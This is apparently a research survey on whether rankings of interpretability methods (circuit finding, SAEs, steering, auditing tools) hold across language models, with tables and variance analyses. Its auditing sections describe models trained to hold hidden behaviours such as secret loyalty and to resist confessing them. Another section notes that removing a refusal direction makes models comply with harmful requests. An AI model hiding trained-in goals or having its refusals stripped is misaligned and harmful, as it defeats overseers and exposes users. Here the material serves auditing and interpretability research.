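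Nikankin and colleagues kept the usual edge scores but changed how they selected edges. They recomputed the scores on resampled training data and dropped edges that helped in some samples and hurt in others. They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the strongest helpful edges and the rest with the strongest edges of either sign. This partly addresses the complaint that CMD brings in too many negative components. Finally, they chose the whole circuit by integer linear programming instead of adding edges greedily.

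Brunello and colleagues scored entire paths from input to output. Their method, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), changes the messages along one path only, whereas ordinary edge patching affects every path that runs through the edge.

The entries' scores on IOI, with CMD first and CPR second, show how uneven the coverage was.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (from MIB) | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.04 / 3.20 | 0.01 / 2.08 |
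| EAP-IG-activations (from MIB) | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.03 / 2.07 | 0.01 / 1.60 |
| Exact edge patching (from MIB) | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | – | – |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | – | – |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | – | – |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | – | – |
| Better edge selection (Nikankin) | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.04 / 3.01 | 0.01 / 2.39 |
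| IPE (Brunello) | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | – | – |

Arad and colleagues single out the hybrid ensemble for its CPR and the entry by Nikankin and colleagues for its CMD, but say there was no clear winner. The hybrid has the highest CPR on GPT-2 and ties for the highest on Qwen. Its team submitted nothing for Gemma or Llama, so the recommendation to continue with ensembles is based on results from the two smallest models.

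The entry by Nikankin and colleagues covers all four models but does not lead on all of them. On IOI, it has the highest CPR on Llama but falls behind EAP-IG-inputs on Gemma. Its CMD on IOI is best or tied for best on three models and 0.01 behind on Gemma. On ARC Easy, it has the best CMD for Gemma, at 0.03, but on the simple multiple-choice task it has a very poor CMD for Llama, at 0.45. The team submitted no ARC results for Llama, where the baselines had diverged most. Arad and colleagues caution that missing results like these may reflect limited memory or computing time before the deadline, and they did not compare how much computing each method needed.

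IPE shows the same pattern as exact edge patching, with a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen. Its CPR falls from 2.24 on GPT-2 to 0.35 on Qwen, where the standard methods score 1.63. Two teams thus found that a method built on precise interventions worked well on GPT-2 Small and poorly on Qwen, which makes a real difference between the models somewhat more plausible. But path-based methods also need a lot of compute, and a shortage of it could have affected both results.

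One team entered the shared task's causal-variable track and extended DAS with nonlinear functions. This raised Llama's scores on the RAVEL questions by 8 to 12 points, but the team submitted no results for Gemma. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn a variable that the model does not contain.

Arad and colleagues also reprint Gemma's addition scores from the section on RAVEL, with DAS at 31. The proceedings version of the MIB paper gives much higher figures for Gemma, with 56 for DAS and 42 for both the neuron mask and the SAE latents. If those are correct, DAS leads on addition in both Gemma and Llama, and the apparent reversal disappears. The paper by Arad and colleagues came later and shares several authors with MIB, so it isn't clear which set is right.

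The leaderboard remained open after the competition. It passes each of a method's scores through a sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ranks methods by the average of the results. This keeps one model with large values from dominating. For example, a rise in CPR from 3.0 to 3.2 adds 0.008 to the transformed score, while a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.048. By default, the average covers only the combinations of model and task that a team submitted, so an entry tested only on GPT-2's IOI task could rank above one that also attempted ARC on Llama. Readers can filter the table to the combinations that all the methods share.

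BlackboxNLP (2026) announced a special track on reproducibility and reliability for its 2026 edition, held alongside EMNLP in Budapest. The track includes a Reproducibility Challenge with a July 30 submission deadline. Repeating exact edge patching on Qwen with a full set of examples would suit this challenge.

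## Studies that repeated a comparison on other models

Outside the four benchmarks, several studies have tried interpretability methods on many models, and their results seem to conflict. One carried a direction from model to model with almost no loss, while another found that steering methods often stopped working on a new model. The conflict is partly explained by differences in what was supposed to carry over. It could be a particular finding (such as a direction in the residual stream that makes a model refuse requests), a regularity (such as a rule about which layers respond to steering), or a ranking of methods, which is what a benchmark publishes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar distinction between methods and conclusions, and treats it as an open question whether either transfers to other kinds of network.

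A finding can transfer to another model even if the ranking of the methods reverses. Suppose method A finds a direction that makes model 1 refuse 60 percent of harmless requests, and method B finds one that makes it refuse 50 percent. In model 2, A finds a direction that produces 30 percent refusals and B finds one that produces 40 percent. Perfectly translating the model 1 directions to model 2 would reproduce those 30 and 40 percent rates, so both findings would transfer, but B would now rank above A.

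Only rankings are directly relevant to benchmark scores. Findings and regularities help explain why a ranking changed. For example, the researchers may have edited the wrong layer of the second model.

### Steering methods on up to 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) reran three steering methods that had each been tested on only a few models. One of them, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favoring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer of the model and the last. Its inventors reported results only for the first generation of Llama models.

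Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, using the best settings for each. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 26 to 32 percent on the original Llama 7B and from 23 to 26 percent on Pythia-6.9B. It stayed the same on five models and fell on three, including a 5-point drop on Qwen2-72B. If the unmodified model counts as a method, this is a rank reversal, because DoLa would beat it in a benchmark that used only the original Llama and lose to it in one that used only Qwen2.

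The likely reason is that DoLa relies on the right answer gaining probability gradually from layer to layer. In the models the researchers plotted, right and wrong answers started gaining probability at the same layer, so the earlier layer offered little useful contrast.

The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A model given pairs such as hot–cold and big–small can usually supply the opposite of a new word. A task vector is the residual stream that such a prompt produces at one layer, and the researcher pastes it into a run without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the researcher adds this sum to the residual stream.

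Da Silva and colleagues tested these vectors on 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which a vector recovered a given share of the accuracy that five examples produce.

| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 75% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 |
| Task vectors | 69 | 54 | 35 |
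| Function vectors, after a search | 76 | 68 | 52 |

Function vectors rank below task vectors with default settings and above them after tuning. To tune function vectors, the researchers tried eight head counts and eight strengths and kept the best result. This favors function vectors because task vectors have only the layer to tune. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the task-vector runs left out Gemma 2 and OLMo 2.

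Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, made function vectors work better on average and task vectors work worse. A benchmark run on base models could therefore rank the two methods differently from one run on assistants.

Some rankings change less from model to model. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) compares written instructions, learned tokens that each stand for a behavior, and a hybrid of the two on seven models from five families. The hybrid did best on all seven. Tokens beat instructions on most models and roughly tied with them on the rest, such as Llama3-8B, where tokens scored 39.5 percent and instructions 40.2 percent. The hybrid's lead is not very surprising, because the hybrid includes both of the other methods.

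Newer benchmarks allow more comparisons across model families. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) covers four steering methods on six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and *SteeringSafety* (2025) covers five methods on Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5. But *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on only two sizes of Gemma 2. On those models, no form of activation steering expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects.

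### Auditing tools on models with planted behaviors

Auditing benchmarks deliberately vary the subject model. Researchers train a hidden behavior into a model and then measure how well a tool helps uncover it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviors such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country. An investigating agent questioned each model through ordinary chat, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

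How much the tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the behavior into each model. They trained some models on documents describing the behavior, then used the milder of two kinds of training against confessing it. On these models, five tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained on example conversations instead, the same tools changed the rate by less than one point. A benchmark with only the first kind of model would have overstated how much the tools help in general.

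The best tool also depended on the behavior. Petri, an automated auditor, talked with the model and gave the agent summaries of those conversations. With these summaries, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone. But it detected a hidden concern with animal welfare more often with chat alone, in 60 runs against 37 with Petri. The gaps are large, although each set of 64 runs covers only four models. All these models started from Llama 3.3 70B, so a difference in architecture can't explain the reversal.

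Changing only the subject matter of a test can have less effect. *Pando* (2026) scored agents with different interpretability tools on decision problems about cars, movies and policies, and the two gradient-based tools came first on all three. This shows that the ranking is somewhat stable across tasks, but it doesn't show that the ranking holds across model families.

### A ranking of training recipes on OLMo and Gemma

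In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) varied both the base model and the way they trained a behavior into it. They ranked these ways of training by how easily interpretability methods uncover the behavior, but did not rank the interpretability methods themselves.

Each test model, or "model organism", has one of three harmless quirks. Some treat eight false facts about baking cakes as true, some favor Italian food, and some mention submarines whenever the subject is military. The researchers used seven training recipes for each quirk. Six train a finished model on example conversations, descriptive documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, with each type of data used either alone or mixed equally with unrelated text. The seventh, integrated training, adds the quirk to the preference data from the model's original post-training.

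A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, whatever the recipe, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. Nearly all appeared at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's.

They started with OLMo2-1B, whose training data is public, and repeated the recipes on Gemma-3-1B. They compared the two models using activation steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The ranking of recipes was largely the same on both models for Italian food, substantially different for the cake facts, and mixed for submarines. The researchers plot the scores and describe the changes, but they don't give a number for how much the rankings changed.

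The integrated version was essentially the hardest or second hardest to interpret for every quirk on both base models. The recipe can't be quite the same on Gemma, however, because Google had already post-trained the starting model. Distillation also lowered the oracles' accuracy for every quirk on both base models. When a clean model learned a quirk from the answers of a model that already had it, the oracles' average accuracy was 16.3 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for the directly trained models. As in AxBench, large differences carried over between models more reliably than small ones.

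Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake models twice with the training data reshuffled, to see whether chance could change the ranking of the recipes. In most cases the scores hardly changed, and in the few exceptions they varied much less than they did between recipes. The cake facts are also the quirk whose ranking differed substantially on Gemma, and the order of the training data probably did not cause that difference. But the check is limited, because it did not include the Gemma models, and because the methods seldom uncovered the cake facts on OLMo, which left many scores near zero with little room to vary.

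The ranking of recipes also differed between interpretability methods, which may be the most relevant result for benchmarks. If documents make a quirk easy to find with oracles while conversations make it easy to find with steering, the choice of recipe affects any comparison of the two methods. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models with several recipes and base architectures.

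### Carrying a direction to another model

Specific findings have carried over to other models better than these rankings have. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found directions in one model and used them in another, for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models. The models come from five families and have 1 to 72 billion parameters.

The study's main example is the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. The study also carried over a direction that scores whether an answer is correct and a probe that separates positive from negative reviews.

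The entries of two models' activation vectors do not correspond, so a direction has to be translated. Armstrong and colleagues run both models on the same unlabeled prompts and use ridge regression to fit a linear map from the source model's activations $X$ to the target's activations $Y$:

$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y, \qquad \delta_{\text{carried}} = \delta_S W$$

Each row of $X$ and $Y$ is one prompt, after subtracting the average, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. $\delta_S$ is the direction in the source model. The researchers compare the effect of the carried direction with that of the target's own direction:

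$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

$E_0$ is the result without either direction. If the target's own direction raises refusals from 0 to 80 percent and the carried direction raises them to 40 percent, recovery is 50 percent.

The result depends heavily on the prompts used to fit the map. The table gives average recovery rates in percent, except for the last column, which gives the review probe's accuracy. The target's own probe averages 89.5 percent.

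| Prompts for fitting the map | Adding refusal | Removing refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Review probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54 | 71 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts from the task | 102 | 82 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| Ordinary questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 78 | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| Math problems only | 2 | 4 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |

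Random directions recovered at most about 1 percent of the refusal effect, so a large push to the activations in an arbitrary direction does not explain the success. Using 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough to recover 102 percent of the effect. Model family and size mattered little. The direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101 percent on Llama-3.1-70B, and the direction from the 70B model recovered 96 percent on the 1B model.

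Armstrong and colleagues explain the role of the prompts with a coverage score, the share of the source direction that the fitting data lets through:

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta_S S \rVert}{\lVert \delta_S \rVert}, \qquad S = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}X$$

As an invented example, suppose each activation has two numbers and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary questions vary a lot in the first number but never in the second, so $S$ keeps 99 percent of the first and none of the second. Coverage is then about 0.59. Adding harmful prompts that vary in the second number could raise it to 0.99.

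The researchers prove that coverage limits the error, provided the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus random noise. If $\theta$ is the angle between the expected carried direction and the target's own, then

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

The factor $\kappa$ depends on the pair of models and is never below 1. With ordinary questions, coverage for refusal was 0.88, which limits the error to about 28 degrees in the best case, where $\kappa = 1$. With the added prompts, coverage was 0.995 and the best-case limit was about 6 degrees. In the experiments, refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent on average, and those with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4 percent.

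The fitting data must include the kind of text the tool is used on. The map fitted on ordinary questions recovered only 16 percent of the gain on ARC, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, but the fitting data contained only questions. Gaps in coverage also explain the same team's earlier finding that maps fitted in one domain fail in others. They may explain why another researcher could not transfer a misalignment direction across four model families, but Armstrong and colleagues did not rerun that experiment.

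The weakest refusal transfer with 16 prompts of each kind recovered only 44 percent. Removing refusal recovered only 82 percent even with the added prompts, because a direction estimated at one layer had to work at every layer. Transferring a separate direction for each layer raised recovery to 101 percent of what the target's own separate directions achieved.

The averages also leave out models on which the method does not work. Mistral-7B refuses only 9 percent of harmful requests, and its own refusal direction never made it refuse more than 20 percent of harmless requests. Armstrong and colleagues therefore used it only as a source. That makes sense for measuring recovery, but a benchmark would have to count Mistral as a failure of the method.

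The depth tests also show that if a benchmark uses only one fixed layer, a poor choice of layer could easily look like a failure of the method. Halfway through the network, the model's own refusal direction made Llama-3.1-8B refuse every harmless request at the best strength but had no effect on Qwen2.5-72B. Three quarters of the way through, it made Qwen refuse every harmless request and Llama only 6 percent.

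Successful transfer makes it less likely that rankings change because models represent refusal or correctness in completely different ways. But Armstrong and colleagues tested only linear directions and a linear probe, not the SAE latents or circuits that are central to SAEBench and MIB.

### Where steering works

A rule for choosing layers would help avoid this kind of mistake. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes steering at the layer where the model's own output matrix can already read the answer. He measures this with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. The score is the share of prompts for which the right word comes out on top:

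$$A(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{top word at layer } \ell = t_i\big]$$

Here $t_i$ is the right answer to prompt $i$, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". No training is involved.

Billa tested the rule on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In all four models, the score was zero for roughly the first three quarters of the layers and then rose steeply. Layers with a higher score also responded more strongly to difference-in-means steering, with a rank correlation between 0.66 and 0.93 in all 12 combinations of model and question type.

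The score also helps predict which concepts researchers can steer. Across 24 pairs of matched answer groups, its peak value had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering strength on five models. Scores from Gemma-2-2B predicted steering almost as well on two models from other families, Qwen2.5-7B (0.85) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.88). But in an earlier comparison across question types with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and could have been due to chance.

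Some of the high correlation comes from concepts that the lens cannot read at all, which hardly respond to steering. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but at least 0.84 on the Qwen and Llama models. The rule also failed badly for geography questions on Gemma. It selected layer 25, where steering had 0.1 percent of its effect at layer 22.

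Billa mostly measures the probability of a single next word, and the rule may not apply to longer answers. On Gemma-2-2B, all five question types had a score of zero up to layer 15, so under the rule, steering at layer 10 should have little effect. But in AxBench, difference-in-means scored higher at layer 10 of the instruction-tuned version than at layer 20. Refusal directions also worked at half depth on most of the models Armstrong and colleagues tested. Unlike changing one word, steering toward a topic or a refusal may need several later layers to take effect.

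A correlation across many models may also not hold within each model family. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tests whether models that share more of their internal representations between languages also transfer skills between languages better. CKA, a common similarity measure, had a weak positive correlation with transfer across 21 models but a zero or negative one in three of four families. The overall correlation came from differences between the families' averages. Another measure had a correlation of −0.90 within the OPT family, but with only five models per family, a random ordering would produce a value that extreme, positive or negative, one time in twelve.

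### Predicting the side effects of SAE steering

A procedure can carry over to another model even when the property it relies on changes. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tries to identify, before any steering, which SAE latents will steer cleanly. Duan measures each latent's stability (whether it changes the output in the same way in different contexts) and its collateral (how many other latents it disturbs for a given effect on the output).

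One researcher fitted a regression to simple properties of 300 latents in each of four models. He then used it to pick latents from a held-out group, some predicted to behave well and others predicted to behave badly, and steered with both kinds on new text.

| Subject model and type of SAE | Gain in correlation over using activation frequency alone | Strongest single property | Screening improved |
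|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, ReLU | 0.39 | Similarity to other latents' directions | Stability and collateral |
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.42 | Direct effect on output scores | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | 0.19 | Length of the encoder vector | Collateral, slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TopK | 0.45 | Direct effect on output scores | Collateral |

On all four models, the regression predicted steering behavior better than activation frequency or activation strength alone. The ranking of individual properties differed between models, so someone who had used only GPT-2 Small might have concluded that latents with close neighbors are the main problem everywhere. On Llama-3.1-8B, screening still worked for collateral, which was 26 percent lower for latents with good predictions than for those with bad ones, but it gave no clear benefit for stability.

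The type of SAE changes along with the model, so either could explain these differences. When Duan repeated the Llama test with SAEs four times as wide, keeping the model, layers and text the same, the benefit of screening changed. Prediction still worked, but screening now helped with stability instead of collateral, and only when he used the latents' direct effect on the output.

### Whether Gemma 2 is typical

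These studies also give some evidence on whether Gemma 2 is representative of other models. Da Silva and colleagues compared architectural features such as the number of layers, attention type and vocabulary size, and found no pattern that explained where steering failed. They singled out only Gemma-2-9B, which Google trained to imitate a larger model. The logit lens gave its top word a probability of nearly 1 even in early layers, unlike in the other models.

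Lens accuracy often drops at the last layer. Billa found that a learned correction removed this drop on Qwen and Pythia but not on Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that Gemma's final layer represents information differently. Duan's predictions were also weakest on Gemma-2-2B, although the SAEs for that model differed from those for the other models.

Gemma 2 did not stand out in this way in the refusal experiments. With the added prompts, average recovery was at least 97 percent on every target, including all three sizes of Gemma 2. The exception was removing refusal from Gemma-2-27B, where even the model's own direction made its answers repetitive. Gemma 2 may therefore be unusual mainly in how its early and final layers relate to the output, which would affect directions in the middle of the network less. If so, methods that rely on the logit lens most need testing on another model family.

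## Calculating how much of a score belongs to the method

When a benchmark runs the same methods on the same models, we can calculate how much of the variation in its scores is associated with the method, the model, or neither. MIB's simple multiple-choice task (MCQA) suits this well because Mueller and colleagues used it to score seven circuit-finding methods on models from three developers. The scores are CMD, the distance between a circuit's behavior and the full model's, so lower is better.

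| Method | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.080 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.083 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.093 |
| EAP, average | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.190 |
| Node patching, integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.267 |
| Node patching, gradient | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.323 |
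| IFR | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.567 |
| Average | 0.213 | 0.239 | 0.236 | 0.229 |

### Splitting the table

The calculation writes the score of method $i$ on model $j$ as a sum of four parts:

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole table, $a_i$ is the method's average minus $\mu$, $b_j$ is the model's average minus $\mu$, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. For IFR on Llama, the first three terms add up to 0.229 + 0.338 + 0.007, or about 0.57. The actual score is 0.48, so the remainder is −0.09. IFR did better on Llama than would be expected from its own average and Llama's average.

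Squaring each part and adding up over all 21 scores splits the total variation exactly:

$$\sum_{i,j}(s_{ij}-\mu)^2 = 3\sum_i a_i^2 + 7\sum_j b_j^2 + \sum_{i,j} e_{ij}^2$$

$$0.5964 = 0.5630 + 0.0028 + 0.0306$$

The method accounts for 94 percent of the variation, the model for 0.5 percent and the remainder for 5 percent. If the scores were pure noise, the shares would average 30, 10 and 60 percent, because those are their shares of the degrees of freedom in a table of seven methods and three models. The variation in MIB's scores on this task therefore comes overwhelmingly from differences between methods, at least when all seven are in the table.

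However, much of that 94 percent comes from methods that score too poorly for anyone to choose. IFR alone supplies 61 percent of the sum of squares attributed to method. Without IFR, the method's share is still 88 percent, because node patching and EAP with average values also score far worse than the rest.

The model's tiny share means only that the three column averages are close together. The three best methods all do worse on Llama than on the other two models, but IFR and EAP with average values do better there, so the differences nearly cancel in the column average.

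### The three leading methods

Someone choosing a method would look mainly at the first three rows. Within those nine scores, the method accounts for 4 percent of the variation, the model for 72 percent and the remainder for 24 percent. The total variation in these scores is about one eightieth of that in the full table, so it has almost no effect on the 94 percent.

The average scores of the three highest-scoring methods differ by at most 0.013. Estimated from the remainder, the standard error of the difference between two such averages is about 0.017, so the table gives no reason to prefer one of them over the others. If the remainder were as large on other models, the benchmark would need about 36 models for a true gap of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, and about nine for a gap of 0.02.

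Rank correlations hide this problem. Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings of $n$ methods through the difference $d_i$ between each method's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation over the seven methods is 0.86 between Qwen and Gemma, 0.86 between Qwen and Llama, and 0.82 between Gemma and Llama. Although the rankings look stable, the top-ranked method is different on each model: EAP-IG-activations on Qwen, EAP-IG-inputs on Gemma and plain EAP on Llama.

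The methods fall into the same three tiers on every model: the three leaders, then EAP with average values and the two kinds of node patching, and finally IFR. If the order within each tier were drawn at random for every model, the rank correlation between two models would still average 0.86. The observed correlations therefore show that the tiers carry over between models, but give no evidence that the order within them does. A benchmark could have a rank correlation of 0.86 between two models even if its scores could not identify the best of its top three methods.

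The same calculation on other parts of MIB gives these shares, in percent.

| Scores | Method | Model | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA, seven methods, three models, CMD | 94 | 0.5 | 5 |
| MCQA without IFR, CMD | 88 | 4 | 8 |
| MCQA without IFR, CPR | 51 | 26 | 23 |
| MCQA, three leaders, CMD | 4 | 72 | 24 |
| IOI, seven methods, four models, CMD | 89 | 1 | 10 |
| IOI, same three leaders, CMD | 26 | 24 | 50 |

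On IOI, the task with sentences about who receives something, the full set of methods gives about the same result as on MCQA. Among the leaders, the shares are close to the 18, 27 and 55 percent that pure noise would give on average in a table of that shape. One score, plain EAP's 0.15 on Qwen, accounts for nearly half of the leaders' remainder.

The method's share of a score depends as much on the metric as on which methods are compared. CPR rewards a circuit for favoring the right answer, even when it does so more strongly than the full model. On the CPR scores that Arad and colleagues list for the same six methods and three models, the method's share falls from 88 to 51 percent. Node patching with integrated gradients, one of the two worst of the six on average by CMD, has the highest CPR on Gemma and Llama, while EAP-IG-inputs has the highest on Qwen. The share should therefore be calculated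 separately for each metric. Karvonen and colleagues similarly warn that SAEBench's metrics differ in scale and noise and cannot be meaningfully combined into one score.

### What the calculation cannot separate

Each cell of MIB's table holds a single score. If EAP-IG-inputs does unusually well on Gemma, Gemma may suit the method (a method-by-model interaction), or the examples used may have favored it by chance. Both effects end up in the remainder, and separating them requires repeated runs of the same method on the same model.

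Chance differences in scores are quite likely on MCQA. According to Arad and colleagues, its training set has 110 examples and each of its two test sets has 50. One shared-task team found that some EAP-IG edge scores change sign from one sample of the data to another. If faithfulness varied across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 50 questions would have a standard error of 0.028. That is larger than most of the gaps between the leaders, although part of this error would cancel because all methods are tested on the same questions.

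A single bad result can also change the split substantially. The shared-task entry by Nikankin and colleagues, which improved how edges are selected, scored 0.08 on Qwen, 0.07 on Gemma and 0.45 on Llama. Adding this entry to the three leaders makes the total variation about 18 times as large and changes the shares to 23, 36 and 41 percent. It matters a great deal whether the 0.45 reflects a real weakness on Llama or a failed run, but one score isn't enough to tell.

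Choosing the leaders after seeing the table is another weakness, because picking three methods with similar averages guarantees that the method's share will be small. But the choice isn't entirely circular, because the same three methods also have the best averages on IOI. Someone who picked them from IOI and then looked at MCQA would have found the same 4 percent. A developer who reads a leaderboard also makes the same selection.

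Even the model's 72 percent share is somewhat uncertain. With only nine scores, noise alone would produce a share that large relative to the remainder about 6 percent of the time.

### Models as a sample

The last weakness is that three models stand in for every model someone might apply the method to. Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for more than 50 years. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* gives the example of a brain region that responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". A researcher could report just that, but would almost certainly prefer to report that the region responds more to nouns than to verbs. That claim also covers words the participants never saw, so the researcher has to treat the six words as a sample and ask how much the result would change with other words.

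In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A researcher tests whether an effect would hold for new participants but not whether it would hold for new words, then draws a conclusion about language in general. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in which the true effect was zero. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among participants or among words, but not both, produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should have. A test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent would then be wrong at least half the time.

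In a benchmark, the questions correspond to the participants, and the subject models correspond to the words. Held-out questions, however many there are, account only for variation between questions, not between subject models.

One of the tests that Forster and Dickinson examined combines the two kinds of variation:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

$F_1$ measures how consistent an effect is across participants, and $F_2$ how consistent it is across words. Suppose a method's lead is very consistent across questions ($F_1 = 20$) but not across models ($F_2 = 2$). The combined value is (20 × 2) / (20 + 2), or about 1.8. Doubling $F_1$ to 40 raises it only to about 1.9. Forster and Dickinson found that the combined statistic closely approximates a more exact test, but that both are very conservative when the words vary little. A benchmark that used it could therefore miss a real lead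 if the models were very similar.

Tal Yarkoni extends the argument beyond words in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). He argues that a verbal claim and the statistics behind it must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and that much of psychology fails this condition. The abstracts of benchmark papers often fail it too. For example, Mueller and colleagues claim in theirs that SAE features are not better than neurons, but they name no model.

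*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), a commentary on Yarkoni's paper, disagrees about the remedy. It argues that repeating an observation in many settings does not make it general, and that only a theory of what the settings have in common can do that. The objection has some force for language models, because nobody can draw a random sample from all models, including future ones, and the next family may differ from every earlier one in a way that matters.

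A few models can also reveal more when they are chosen to test an explanation than when they are sampled. To test whether Gemma scores low on carrying because it splits numbers into digits, comparing two otherwise similar models, only one of which splits numbers, would be more useful than testing ten models chosen for convenience. But most of the differences between models in MIB have no explanation yet. Until someone can explain why EAP-IG-activations does badly on science questions in Llama, the only way to predict what will happen on the next model is to measure how often such failures occur.

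### How much a second win is worth

Suppose two methods are equally good, so each has a 1/2 chance of scoring higher on any given model. A method named in advance would win on both of two independent models with probability 1/4, and on all of five with probability 1/32. If neither method was named in advance, the probability that one of them wins on every model is twice as high, at 1/2 for two models and 1/16 for five. Beating a single rival on two models is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

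Winning on a second model too is stronger evidence that a method is better when many methods compete. If all seven SAE varieties in SAEBench were equally good, the winner on Gemma-2-2B would have only a one-in-seven chance of also winning on a second, independent model.

Counting tasks as if they were models makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. In MIB's test of causal variables, a mask over neurons beat SAE latents in all 16 combinations of variable and model. If those were 16 independent coin tosses, the chance of winning all of them would be 1 in 65,536. But the results come from only two models, so for a claim about a third model, the chance of winning two tosses, 1 in 4, is more relevant.

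Models in one family are not independent either, since they share a developer and usually a tokenizer, an architecture and much of their training data. Suppose each new size of Gemma has a 90 percent chance of giving the same winner as the size before it. If two equally good methods are tested on five sizes, the one named in advance has a 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.33, probability of winning on all five, compared with 0.03 if the sizes were independent. Winning on all five sizes would then be little more evidence than winning on one.

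### A design that would separate the explanations

To separate the method, the model, their interaction and noise, researchers would have to run every method on every model, several times each. For training methods such as SAEs, a repeat means training again from a new random start. For circuit methods, it means drawing new examples. With $m$ models and $r$ repeats, the variance of the difference between two methods' averages is

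$$\mathrm{Var} = 2\left(\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{int}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2}{m r}\right)$$

where $\sigma_{\mathrm{int}}$ is the spread of the interaction from model to model and $\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}$ is the spread between repeats. More repeats shrink only the second term. If the two spreads are 0.03 and 0.02, ten repeats on two models give a standard error of 0.031, while three repeats on six models give 0.019 with fewer runs. Repeats are still necessary, because without them nobody can estimate the two spreads separately, but beyond two or three the computing time is better spent on another model.

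The claim that Matryoshka SAEs are better is a good candidate for such a test. Researchers could compare them with BatchTopK and TopK SAEs on seven models of about two billion parameters, each from a different family. They would tune all three varieties on two of the models, with the same number of trials for each. They would then fix the settings, including a rule for choosing the layer, and score the SAEs on the other five models. A variety that won only because of its tuning on Gemma should lose its lead on those five.

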